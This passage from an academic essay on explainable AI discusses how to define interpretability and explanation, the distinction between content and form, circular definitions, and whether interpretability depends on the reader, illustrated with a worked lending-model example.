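A list of familiar words may leave even more for the reader to work out. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call a system "comprehensible" if it outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its decision. Such a system can still be a black box, unlike an "interpretable" one, whose mathematics the user can study. In one of their examples, the symbols stand for objects in a photograph, and the user infers that these objects are often found together in a factory.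 The user makes this connection from their own knowledge, so two users may make different ones. If System B attached the words "late payments, overdraft" to its refusal, one applicant might read them as two separate reasons, while another might think the overdraft counted only because it led to the late payments.

Doran and colleagues conclude that comprehensible and interpretable systems make explanations possible but do not provide them. A "truly explainable" system would also do the reasoning, for instance by combining its symbols with a store of knowledge about how the things those symbols represent are related. They sketch such a system but do not build one. They don't require its explanations to be complete, since doctors also simplify when they explain a diagnosis to a patient.

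Numbers need the same kind of addition. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence and its interpretation. Evidence e is any objective information taken from a model, such as its weights. An interpretation is a function g that gives the evidence a meaning. The explanation E of a model M's output ŷ for an input x is then

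E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

The numbers +6, +2 and −2 are evidence. They explain System A's refusal only together with the interpretation that each is the number of points a fact added to the score. That interpretation is true because System A works by adding up those points. When the lender uses the same numbers, taken from the analyst's formula, to explain System B, the interpretation has to be something like "this is how much each fact counted in System B's decision".

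Rizzo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis that should be testable. System B refused the copy with one fewer late payment, which is evidence against this interpretation, even though the analyst read the numbers off the formula correctly. Rizzo and colleagues add that people tend to interpret evidence in terms of intentions and beliefs, as they do with one another's behaviour, and that the resulting interpretation may be plausible without being faithful to the model.

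This division falls within content, in the sense used earlier in this section. The bar chart has content only if its readers know what the bars stand for. Without labels, it cannot describe either system correctly or incorrectly.

### Interpreting as rewriting

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use "interpretation" for something that happens after an explanation has been given. They start from philosophical theories of scientific explanation, one of which holds that we explain an event by deducing it from laws and observed facts. A list of all of a neural network's weights, its inputs and the rule that it picks the most probable class allows such a deduction, so it explains the network's output. Making the list a thousand times longer makes it harder to understand but no less an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues would therefore count a printout of System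 B's 5,000 answers as an explanation that somebody still has to interpret, whereas Miller would not count it as an explanation.

On this view, interpreting an explanation means turning it into one that is easier to understand. One way is to explain fewer things. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value |x| of any number. For positive inputs, one can replace the explanation "it outputs |x|" with the simpler "it outputs x". Erasmus and colleagues call the second explanation local relative to the first, because it explains a subset of what the first explains. Another way is to approximate, as when the analyst replaces System B's trees with a formula that usually gives the same result. A third is to use an equivalent structure that is more familiar to the reader.

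Only the third way leaves the content unchanged, apart from any loss of precision the reader accepts. For System A, for example, the lender could publish a grid instead of the formula, with late payments down the side, open loans along the top, and in each cell the number of years in the job an applicant needs for approval. A grid for up to 12 late payments and five open loans has 13 × 6 = 78 cells. The cell for two late payments and one open loan contains a 4, because with four years in the job the formula gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 4 = 4, just below the threshold of 5. Within its range, the grid gives the same decisions as the formula, but our applicant can see at a glance that four years in the job would have been enough, without having to calculate it.

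Erasmus and colleagues give a reason why such rewriting helps. Someone can understand a statement in English but not its equivalent in another language, so understanding depends on presentation as well as content. However, they separate content from form differently than this section does. In their view, replacing a variable v in an explanation with its meaning, "radiologically white tissue", produces a new explanation that differs from the old one in every part. By the test of possible models, it is the same explanation in better words, provided that v does stand for white tissue. The choice matters little as long as one can distinguish this kind of rewriting from approximation, which can introduce errors.

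### Experiments on form

If form matters by itself, people should do better with some presentations than with others when the content stays the same. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports an early experiment that compared decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of if-then rule as ways of presenting models that sort cases into classes. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), the participants were 51 non-experts who had to classify cases themselves. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

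The comparison may not be only about form. One kind of rule was "oblique", meaning that a condition can combine several facts in a weighted sum, as System A does, while ordinary rules test one fact at a time. Tables, trees and ordinary rules can express the same decisions, but Colomb (1999) notes in *Representation of propositional expert systems as partial functions* that translating one into another often produces an unmanageably large result, so a table that beats a tree on a small problem might be useless on a bigger one.

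Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, isolated the effect of presentation more strictly by showing the same 18 rules for predicting disease risk in four layouts, each to a different group. The first group saw an ordinary list of text. The other three saw the rules lined up so each medical measurement had its own column, with the conditions in text, coloured graphics or both. The rules came from diabetes data, but people in a pilot study had guessed the answers from what they knew about age and weight, so Yuan and colleagues renamed the measurements after minerals and invented the disease.

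The experiment had 338 participants, and the analysis covered 303 of them. In one task, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that applied to a person with, for example, high calcium. Those who saw the rules as a text list took a little over 40 seconds per question on average, and those who saw them in columns took about 19 seconds less. In a second task, which went from predictions back to measurements, columns saved 7 to 11 seconds. Accuracy differed from that of the text list by at most three percentage points.

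This is good evidence that form matters by itself, though mainly for speed. The participants had generous time limits, and nearly all of them reached the right answers even with the text list. A loan officer with a minute for each application might well make more mistakes with the slower layout, but the experiment did not test that. Most of the benefit came from the columns, since replacing text with graphics saved less than one additional second in the first task and about four in the second.

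A form of explanation that readers find easy can also lead them to conclude too much. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in Britain, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. These were a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements, a counterfactual sentence, and the model itself, which was either a decision tree or a formula. All the explanations were true, because the researchers used only simple models and took the explanations directly from them.

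For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first. One statement of the second kind, used with the bar chart, was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart showed how important these measurements were but not whether raising them would increase or decrease the predicted risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

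| Explanation | Right about what it contained |
|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the second kind of statement. They did best with the counterfactual sentence, where 39% correctly answered that they couldn't infer the statement, and significantly worse with the other three explanations. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right a third of the time. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who read too much into the explanation were also more confident than those who recognized its limits.

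These results do not isolate the effect of form, because each kind of explanation had its own content as well as its usual presentation. Each participant also judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the differences may be due to the statements. The experiment does show that true content in a popular form is not enough to prevent false beliefs. Many people who received the loan table would probably conclude that the lender deducted three points for each late payment. They would be right about System A, but only by luck, since the table would look the same if the lender deducted a flat six points for late payments.

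### Whether form and content can be separated

Xuan and colleagues considered giving all four explanations the same form but decided this would make some needlessly hard to understand. Their decision suggests an objection to separating content from form, since choosing a form also means choosing content. A heatmap can mark which parts of an image mattered but can't express a condition such as "unless the applicant has an overdraft", and a letter can't set out 500 decision trees. A bar chart of the three contributions looks complete without the threshold of 5, so a lender that uses one may never mention how close the applicant came to approval.

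Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, give the objection a philosophical basis. The question of why a car is red has many true answers, such as that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that somebody painted it, or that the dealer had no other colour. Each is a reason, but which of them is an explanation depends on whether the person asking is in a physics lesson or wondering about a friend's odd choice of car. Besold and Uckelman require an explanation to be at least approximately true, to be relevant to the purpose of the question, and to enable the hearer to act in a more informed way. On this account, the content of an explanation depends on who is asking, so one cannot settle the content first and then decide how to present it.

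Selection and presentation are different choices, although the objection is right that they influence each other. Zhong's framework allows for this influence by assigning both to the same role, which takes account of the audience. If the bar chart omits the threshold, the lender can find the omission by comparing the chart with the list of claims it meant to communicate, then draw a line at 5. Making the labels larger would not restore that missing content. Besold and Uckelman's point is also mainly about selection. Once it is clear that the applicant wants to know how to qualify next time, the lender can still give the answer in a sentence or a grid, and either version can be right or wrong about System A.

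In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues study how to present credit-scoring rules, including rules extracted from neural networks, as decision tables and diagrams. A loan officer may find such a table much easier to use than a list of rules. But if a rule was extracted incorrectly, the table will contain the same error, and redrawing it will not correct the rule.

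The division works less well when an explanation suggests something without stating it. "You have only two years in your job" and "you have two years in your job" are true of the same applicants, but the first suggests that a longer time would have helped. That happens to be correct for System A. If a model ignored employment, the first sentence would be misleading without containing a false claim. A list of recorded claims would not include this suggestion, because it comes from the word "only" and from what readers expect of a refusal letter. Xuan and colleagues recommend that explanations state their limits. The lender could add a note under the table of contributions saying that the figures do not show how the score would change with fewer late payments.

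## Circular definitions and how to avoid them

The distinction between content and form helps with an old complaint about these terms, that researchers define them by one another. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 words that authors often use interchangeably, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", and report that circular definitions are common. One of their examples is "something is explainable when we can interpret it". This doesn't help readers who don't already know what "interpret" means, because they may look it up and find that to interpret something is to explain it.

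### How the circle arises

The circle is easiest to see by substitution. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or to present it in understandable terms, to a human. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an explanation as the features "of the interpretable domain" that contributed to a decision. Together, the two definitions give:

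1. A system is interpretable if somebody can explain it to a person.
2. To explain it is to list the features, from an interpretable domain, that contributed to its decision.
3. So a system is interpretable if somebody can list for a person the features, from an interpretable domain, that contributed to its decision.

The third line still contains "interpretable", and replacing the word with its definition again would only make the line longer. The lender could not use this definition to find out whether System B is interpretable, because it would first have to know whether late payments and overdrafts belong to an interpretable domain.

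Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, compared how six reference works define "interpretation" and "explanation". Five of them define interpretation using "explain" or "explanation", while Wikipedia defines it as assigning meanings. Palacio and colleagues conclude that the dictionary definitions are circular, but the entries they reproduce don't quite support this, because none of the six entries for "explanation" mentions interpretation. They refer instead to making something plain, clear or understandable. The definitions become circular only when a researcher adds a definition of explanation that depends on the word "interpretable".

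### Whether any author's own definitions are circular

The substitution above took its two definitions from different papers. Palacio and colleagues tabulate definitions from 12 earlier works, ten of which have an entry for only one of the two terms. An author who defines only one term may leave a gap, but the definition usually becomes circular only when combined with someone else's. For example, the paper that introduced SHAP calls an explanation an "interpretable approximation" of a complex model, and a later paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues defines interpretability by how easy it is to understand the explanation.

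Doshi-Velez and Kim leave "explanation" undefined, so their account is incomplete rather than circular. Montavon and colleagues define both terms and avoid circularity by using examples to show what counts as an interpretable domain. Images and texts qualify because people can look at images and read texts, but sequences of unknown words and undocumented input features do not. By this standard, late payments and overdrafts form an interpretable domain, but the lender's internal codes F07 and F12 do not, and we can tell the difference without knowing what an explanation is.

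The combined definition also uses "interpretable" in two senses. Sheh and Monteath point to an earlier distinction between an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, and an interpretable representation, which is a way of showing any model to its user. Doshi-Velez and Kim define the interpretability of a whole system, while Montavon and colleagues require only a representation that people can read. If we separate the two senses, the third line above becomes "a system is interpretable if somebody can list what contributed to its decision in terms that people can read". This definition isn't circular, though it may count too many black boxes as interpretable.

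*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or to give the meaning, in understandable terms. It also requires an explanation to be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. A page or so later, it uses "comprehensibility" as another name for interpretability. Taken together, these definitions make interpretability the ability to give explanations that are themselves interpretable, which is circular. But the same passage describes interpretability as the extent to which people can understand a model or its prediction. If this is the real definition, it is not circular, but its meaning depends on what "understand" means.

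Guidotti and colleagues also point out that such definitions assume the terms in an explanation need no explanation themselves. The applicant may ask what counts as a late payment, and then what counts as the due date. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, recall a BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that the answer depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could lead to endless further questions. This is a regress rather than a circle, because each answer adds something new. In practice it stops when the person has no more questions.

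Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reject defining an explainable AI as simply one that "produces explanations about its functioning", partly because this would first require a definition of "explanation". They instead define it as one that, for a given audience, produces "details or reasons" that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. This definition replaces "explanation" with ordinary words, but does not specify which details are suitable.

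### Palacio and colleagues: starting from facts

Palacio and colleagues start with the explanandum, the thing to be explained, which they require to be a fact that people can establish before anyone explains anything. Many facts about a neural network qualify, including the value of every weight, the equations that connect the neurons, the network's error on a given input, and the gradient, which indicates how quickly that error changes as the input changes. Nobody disputes such facts unless the program has a bug.

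Palacio and colleagues define an explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. They use the word only for the process and call its product the explanans. If only another program reads the product, they regard the process as verification, not explanation.

Interpretation is "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". A network that classifies images produces a list of numbers. People take the position of the largest number to stand for the predicted class, though nothing in the list itself indicates this. Similarly, people have to agree on what the colours in a heatmap stand for.

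For System A, the explanandum is the three weights, the threshold and the applicant's figures. The lender describes these facts by multiplying each figure by its weight, which gives the explanans, the list +6, +2, −2. The interpretation is that each number is how many points the corresponding figure added to the score, and that points count against the applicant.

These definitions may be circular. Interpretation is defined as something one does to an explanation, and explanation is defined in terms of facts, description and understanding. Palacio and colleagues also hold that understanding always comes about through a description followed by an assignment of meaning, which is interpretation. Explanation then requires understanding, understanding requires interpretation, and interpretation requires an explanation. Defining interpretation as assigning meaning to a description removes the circularity,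 because the definition no longer depends on the word "explanation". The lender can recognize +6, +2, −2 as a description of System A before it knows whether the list helps anyone to understand anything.

To avoid a circular definition, it is enough that the explanandum can be identified independently. Palacio and colleagues go further than necessary by requiring it to be self-evidently true. If the lender copied a weight incorrectly, its explanation would be false, but the definition of explanation would be no more circular. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, accept that a false explanation is still an explanation.

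Starting from true facts does not ensure a good explanation either. Palacio and colleagues write that their framework guarantees fidelity, in the sense of preserving relevant information, because an explanation applies a well-defined function to valid inputs. The analyst's formula is a counterexample. The analyst used a well-defined procedure to fit it to a correct record of System B's decisions on past applicants, yet it leaves out overdrafts.

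### What, how and why

Palacio and colleagues compare methods by asking three questions about each. "What" concerns the kind of facts the method starts from and the kind of description it produces, just as a mathematician states which values a function accepts and returns. "How" concerns the procedure that turns those facts into the description, not how the model reaches its prediction, because the explanation is supposed to help people find that out.

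The question "why" belongs to the interpretation, which may or may not be causal. If the method shows only a correlation, the question remains unanswered, which Palacio and colleagues allow. Someone who discovers that a model is unfair can stop using it without knowing why it is unfair.

They apply the questions to LIME, SHAP and MDNet. Like LIME, SHAP fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs, but it uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the inputs, as if they were players who had produced it together. MDNet is a network that diagnoses bladder cancer from images and writes its diagnosis as text. For each word, it also produces a 14 × 14 grid of numbers that indicates which parts of the image it gave weight to.

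| Question | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it starts from | An input and the model's prediction | An input and the model's prediction | The network's internal activations |
| What it produces | Weights of a linear formula | Weights of a linear formula | A grid of attention values for each word |
| How | Alter the input, record the predictions, fit a formula | The same, with conditions that leave only one solution | Train an attention module with the rest of the network, then compute a grid for each word |
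| Interpretation | Influence of each feature near this input | Average contribution of each feature to the prediction | What the model attended to while writing the word |

None of the three interpretations is causal. LIME and SHAP rely on an approximate formula and altered inputs that may not resemble any real case. For MDNet, researchers dispute whether the numbers engineers call "attention" correspond to attention in the everyday sense.

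The table shows that LIME and SHAP start from the same facts and produce the same kind of object, so much of the difference between them lies in what their numbers mean. System A shows why this matters. Suppose the average applicant has half a late payment a year. Applied to System A's score, LIME would give the weight for late payments, 3. SHAP in its usual version would multiply that weight by the applicant's distance from the average, giving 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5. The lender's own table of contributions has +6. All three figures are correct, but an applicant who took 4.5 for the number of points added to the score would be wrong. Palacio and colleagues observe that most research develops methods of explanation and neglects interpretation, and they ask researchers to state the interpretation clearly.

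Palacio and colleagues also conclude from the first row that inputs and predictions alone are not a sufficient explanandum, because other researchers have trained networks that fool both LIME and SHAP. Palacio and colleagues designed the framework and applied it to the three methods themselves. Their comparison shows that their vocabulary can describe quite different methods, but not that other researchers would fill in the table the same way.

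### The argument in general form

The approach does not depend on the exact wording Palacio and colleagues chose. Combined with the distinction between content and form, it gives a more general argument:

1. A definition is circular if replacing the words in it by their own definitions eventually brings back the word it defines.
2. Content consists of claims about a model. One can identify these claims and check them by referring to the model's inputs, weights, calculations and outputs.
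3. Surface form consists of the words, numbers or pictures that present the claims. One can find out whether a form is suitable by referring to what a particular reader is able to read and use.
4. An explanation is content presented in a form that is suitable for its reader. A model is interpretable to a reader to the extent that the reader can understand how it works, either from the model itself or from such an explanation.
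5. The descriptions of content and form in premises 2 and 3 do not use the words "explanation" or "interpretable".
6. Therefore neither definition in premise 4 brings back the word it defines.

The second premise holds for "the late payments added six points", which anyone with System A's formula can check. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the third premise, because they did not need to define "explanation" before measuring how quickly people could use a text list and a set of columns.

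By this argument, Palacio and colleagues also use "interpretation" for two different things. One is a convention of form, such as using red for high values. Such a convention cannot be false, and they note that blue would often work just as well if everyone agreed on it. The other is a claim about the model, which belongs to content and can be false, for example the claim that a high value marks a part of the image the model relied on.

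Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) formalize the distinction in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*. They begin with a formal language, which has a vocabulary of symbols and rules for building sentences. An explanation is either a set of sentences in that language or a mathematical structure that gives the sentences their meaning. Their example is the sentence "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane", and the corresponding structure could be a table showing which combinations of facts make the sentence true. They rely on an established result in logic that changing symbols consistently does not change whether a sentence is true. The lender could therefore replace "late payments" with F07 throughout a rule without changing what the rule asserts.

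This definition contains neither "interpretable" nor "understand", so it is not circular in the way Guidotti and colleagues' is. But it is so broad that a program that attached the sentence "the applicant has a record" to every refusal would be producing explanations. Barbiero and colleagues present the breadth as an advantage because it lets them include several earlier definitions, but a definition can avoid circularity and still fail to separate explanations from useless remarks.

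### Interpretation before or after explanation

Authors disagree about where interpretation belongs relative to explanation. Palacio et al. and Erasmus et al. place it after explanation. Montavon et al. place it before, because they need an interpretable domain from which to choose the features. Rizzo et al. treat it as part of the explanation.

Atakishiyev and colleagues also put interpretation first and appeal to mathematical logic, where an interpretation assigns a fixed meaning to each symbol and the meaning of a whole expression follows from its parts. On this view, someone must first specify that L is the number of late payments and Y the number of years in the job, since otherwise 3L + 2D − Y is only arithmetic. Interpretability is then a property that a trained model has before it makes any prediction, while explainability concerns the reasons for a particular prediction. They admit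 that this departs from ordinary usage, because a deep network with an added explanation module becomes explainable while remaining hard to interpret, whereas we normally expect people to understand what they explain.

Beisbart and Räz object to putting the explanation first. Computer scientists who want to make a model more interpretable start with a model they don't understand, and they usually have no explanation to interpret. This is a good objection to Erasmus and colleagues' view as an account of how researchers use the word. It has less force against Palacio and colleagues, who can say that researchers have many facts about the model and still need to describe them and give the description a meaning.

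The argument from content and form works whether explanation or interpretation comes first. If explanation comes first, the lender lists +6, +2 and −2, then adds that these are points. If interpretation comes first, an analyst works out that each weight is a number of points per late payment, loan or year, and the lender presents the result in a letter to the applicant. Either way, the lender tells the applicant that two late payments added six points, and can check that claim against System A.

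The definitions become circular again only if someone accepts both orders, with explanation before interpretation and interpretation before explanation, and uses the same narrow definitions for each. If an interpretation is always the meaning of an explanation, and an explanation is always the presentation of an interpretation, neither can come first. Zhong allows both orders but avoids this circle, because in that framework people can interpret an event, a representation or a model as well as an account of one. An analyst can therefore interpret a model before anyone has explained it.

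### What "understanding" leaves open

The argument relies on the word "understand" without defining it, so the definitions are incomplete but not circular. Any series of definitions has to stop at some undefined word, and it is reasonable to stop at a word if people largely agree on how to apply it.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, deliberately ends the chain of definitions at understanding. Fleisher calls a system transparent and interpretable if the people it concerns can understand it, and explainable if it comes with an explanation that puts them in a position to understand why it made a decision. Researchers can then use the detailed theories of understanding that philosophers already have instead of inventing their own.

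Some of those theories could make the definitions circular again. Beisbart and Räz report that understanding why something happened requires explanatory information. If an explanation is whatever helps a person understand why, and a person understands why by having an explanation, each term is defined by the other. One can avoid this by defining explanation in terms of understanding a whole subject rather than understanding why something happened, or by describing understanding as a set of abilities.

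Sokol and Flach likewise define explainability through understanding, but they say more about how understanding comes about. A person, or a program on the person's behalf, reasons about information from the model using what the person already knows. A small decision tree is both transparent and explainable to someone who can read it. A large tree is just as transparent, but most people can no longer reason about it. An algorithm can then do part of the reasoning, for example by finding a neighbouring branch that leads to a different decision and reporting how the two branches differ. This account fits the second and third premises of the argument quite well, because the facts come from the model and the two trees differ in what a reader can do with those facts.

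### Who chooses the facts

The second premise needs a qualification, because the model determines whether a claim about it is true but not which true claims belong in an explanation. System A has three weights, a threshold, a training end date and a file size in bytes. Palacio and colleagues would accept any of these as facts to describe, and nothing in the model marks the file size as irrelevant to the refusal.

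*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* recommends taking the terms of an explanation from knowledge of the subject, which narrows the choice without consulting individual readers. In lending, this would favour terms such as late payments and open loans over bytes. But the people affected do not always know the subject's terms, and many loan applicants would not know what a debt-to-income ratio is. Applicants also differ in what they want to know, as Miller's work on contrastive questions showed.

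So the definition of content does refer to the reader, but it isn't circular, because the lender can describe the reader by a question that contains neither of the disputed words, such as "What change would have got me the loan?" The premise should be that whether the content is true depends only on the model, while which content to include depends on both the model and the reader's question. What counts as an explanation then can't be determined from the model alone, which people who want an objective definition may not welcome.

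Sovrano and Vitali argue that one cannot define explainability as the ability to explain without first saying what explaining is. They take their answer from the philosopher Achinstein, for whom an explanation is an answer to a question, given with the intention of producing understanding. To score explainability, they use language models to estimate how well a text answers a standard set of questions, such as why, how, what and when, about each aspect of its subject. In experiments on a healthcare system and a financial one, including two user studies with more than 190 participants, they found that higher scores were statistically significantly associated with greater explainability.

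Because the questions are the same for everyone, the score does not depend on the opinions of particular readers. It also does not depend on the model, so the letter about late payments would score the same for System A, where it is true, as for System B, where it is false. The letter therefore still has to be checked separately against the model.

### Definitions by a test

Researchers can avoid the circle more directly by defining interpretability through a task that people perform. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test, for example, people predict a model's output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* turns a similar test into a definition. Anyone can apply such a test without first defining "explain" or "understand".

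Sokol and Flach propose testing understanding by asking questions, as teachers do. Once the applicant has read the letter, the lender could ask what System A would decide with one fewer late payment, or with one more year in the job. Sokol and Flach warn that a person can memorize answers without understanding them, so some questions should be ones the letter does not answer directly. For example, the lender could ask about a different applicant, with no late payments and three open loans. Someone who understands the formula can work out that this applicant's score is 6 minus the years in the job, so approval requires at least two years.

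Defining a term by a test avoids circularity, but the test may not measure what people meant by the word. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so no one can judge whether a formal definition captures the concept. The same objection applies to tests. If one researcher tests whether people can predict a model's output and another tests whether they can identify the cause of a refusal, there is no agreed concept for deciding which of them has measured interpretability.

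## Whether interpretability belongs to the model or to its reader

The result of a test like the one Sokol and Flach propose depends on both the model and the person taking the test. Suppose the applicant answers all the lender's questions about System A correctly, while a neighbour who isn't used to formulas gets most of them wrong. We could conclude that System A is interpretable to the applicant but not to the neighbour, or that it is interpretable and the neighbour needs some practice.

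Much technical work treats interpretability as a property of the model. Researchers count the terms in a formula or the questions in a tree and call the smaller model more interpretable, without mentioning who will read it. The interpretability penalty that Rudin and colleagues use can be a count of this kind. Barceló and colleagues compare models by how much work a computer needs to do, so their comparison involves no human reader. The definitions by Miller and by Doshi-Velez and Kim instead treat a model as interpretable only to somebody. Rudin partly agrees, since she requires the constraints on a model to make it useful to someone.

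If interpretability belongs to the model, the lender can tell whether System A is interpretable by looking at its formula. If it is a relation between a model and a reader, the lender has to find out what its loan officers and applicants can do with the formula, which may differ between the two groups.

### Six readers of one lending system

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is interpretable. It defines interpretability as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in whatever the system discloses about its workings and training data. It distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a system, and a loan application is one of its examples.

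| Role | In the loan example | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers, or a contractor's | How to improve the system |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | Whether they have given the system the right data |
| Executors | Senior staff responsible for the decisions | Whether the decisions are good |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and how to challenge or change that |
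| Data-subjects | Past applicants whose records trained the system | How their data affects decisions about others |
| Examiners | Financial regulators and the ombudsman | Whether past or possible future outputs are acceptable |

Information that helps one of these people can be useless to another. The contributions +6, +2 and −2 help the applicant, but not a past borrower who is considering asking the lender to delete their record and may want to know whether that would change anything. Deletion would leave System A's three weights unchanged until the lender retrained the model, whereas a model that compares each new applicant directly with stored records would change at once. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that only disclosure about the system itself helps data-subjects, who never see its outputs, while senior staff mainly need explanations of outputs.

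The roles can also conflict. A developer and an applicant may both have good reason to want an interpretable system, but want different systems. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want its system to be highly interpretable to applicants, because they could then game it.

The six roles indicate what people want to know, but not what they can follow. An accountant and a school-leaver who both apply for loans have the same role, but the formula may be obvious to the accountant and meaningless to the school-leaver. Tomsett and colleagues illustrated the roles with scenarios but did not test them on people. Even in hypothetical cases, the roles are sometimes hard to assign. They debated, for example, whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment.

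### What the reader already knows

Differences between people in the same role are central to Sokol and Flach's account. They define explainability by how people reason with what they already know, so two people given the same information about a system can understand it differently, or one of them can fail to understand it at all.

Rudin's definition of a black box includes models too complicated for any human to understand, so it ignores differences between people. Sokol and Flach replace the sharp line between black boxes and other models with a continuous spectrum, on which a model's place depends partly on the observer's mental capacity and knowledge.

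They also adopt a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on a light has a functional understanding of the circuit, which is enough to use it. Someone who knows that closing the circuit lets a current heat the filament has a structural understanding and can apply it to other circuits. A loan officer with years of experience of System B may have a good functional understanding of it, while a newly hired developer who has read the code is beginning to develop a structural one, so neither simply understands the system better than the other.

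If interpretability is relative to the reader, a lender could use that as an excuse. It could publish a formula with 5,000 engineered features and blame applicants for lacking the background knowledge to follow it, or point to one specialist who can. A lender can't do this if it has to name its intended readers in advance, as the approach of Tomsett and colleagues encourages. Some limits also apply to all human readers, since no amount of background knowledge lets anyone keep System B's 500 trees in mind.

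### An equation with the reader in it

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, the 2025 paper by Pietro Barbiero and colleagues that defines interpretability as reaching the same results from the same inputs, makes the reader part of the mathematics. Its definition has three ingredients: the model m, a function h that stands for the user's reasoning, and a translation τ from the model's terms into the user's. The model m is interpretable to the user h through τ if, for every input x,

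τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

We can run the model and translate its output, or we can translate the input and let the user work out the answer. If both methods always give the same answer, the paper says that the model has "inference equivariance" with the user.

To try this on System A, suppose that late payments (L), open loans (D) and years in the job (Y) can each be only 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible applicants. Our reader's rule is "The lender refuses people with two or more late payments." The translation turns L = 2 into "two or more late payments" and L = 0 or 1 into "fewer than two", drops the other two facts, and turns the system's output code into "refused" or "approved".

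For our applicant, who has two late payments, System A and the reader's rule both give "refused". For an applicant with one late payment, two open loans and one year in the job, System A calculates 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 and refuses again, but the reader expects an approval. This table shows when System A refuses:

| | No open loans | One open loan | Two open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | Never | Never | Never |
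| One late payment | Never | Only with 0 years in the job | Always |
| Two late payments | With 0 or 1 year in the job | Always | Always |

The rule matches System A for 22 of the 27 applicants. It is wrong about four applicants with one late payment, whom System A refuses, and one with two late payments, whom System A approves. Because the equation doesn't hold for every input, System A is not completely interpretable to this reader, but the paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree and would call System A partly interpretable. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* had already proposed measuring this degree by u, the share of inputs on which two systems agree to within the chosen tolerance. Here u is 22/27, or about 81%.

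That figure should be compared with 56%, the score of someone who knew nothing about System A and always guessed "approved", because the system approves 15 of the 27 applicants. The figure also counts all 27 equally, while real applicants are probably not spread so evenly. If 90% of real applicants had no late payments, the reader's rule would be right at least 90% of the time.

The paper concludes that any function is interpretable in principle, because this requires only that some user and some translation satisfy the equation. Under this definition, calling a model interpretable without naming a user means very little.

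Surrogates complicate the relation because the surrogate has to match the model and the reader's understanding has to match the surrogate. Suppose the analyst's formula agrees with System B for 95% of applicants, and a reader's rule agrees with the formula for 90%. The rule then agrees with System B for between 85% and 95% of applicants, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. Where they overlap, the reader is accidentally right about System B because the rule departs from the formula where the formula is wrong.

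### Checking every case

Anyone can check the equation by hand for all 27 possible applicants. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases, so a model with 100 such inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

The paper reduces the number of checks by checking concepts instead of raw inputs. It defines a concept as a description, such as "red", together with the objects it is true of. Suppose the lender's raw record has twelve yes-or-no entries, one for each month, showing whether the payment was late. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible payment histories, but System A uses only the number of late months, which has 13 possible values. "Exactly two late months" is a concept that covers 66 histories. If the reader and System A agree about one of these histories, they agree about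 all 66, as long as the other facts are the same.

This works on two conditions. The concepts must preserve everything in the raw data that affects the output, and the translation must be sound, meaning that the reader's word applies to the same objects as the model's. System B would break the first condition if its trees distinguished a late payment last month from one ten months ago. The paper proves that when both conditions hold, K yes-or-no concepts require at most 2ᴷ checks, so using ten concepts in place of 100 inputs would require at most 1,024.

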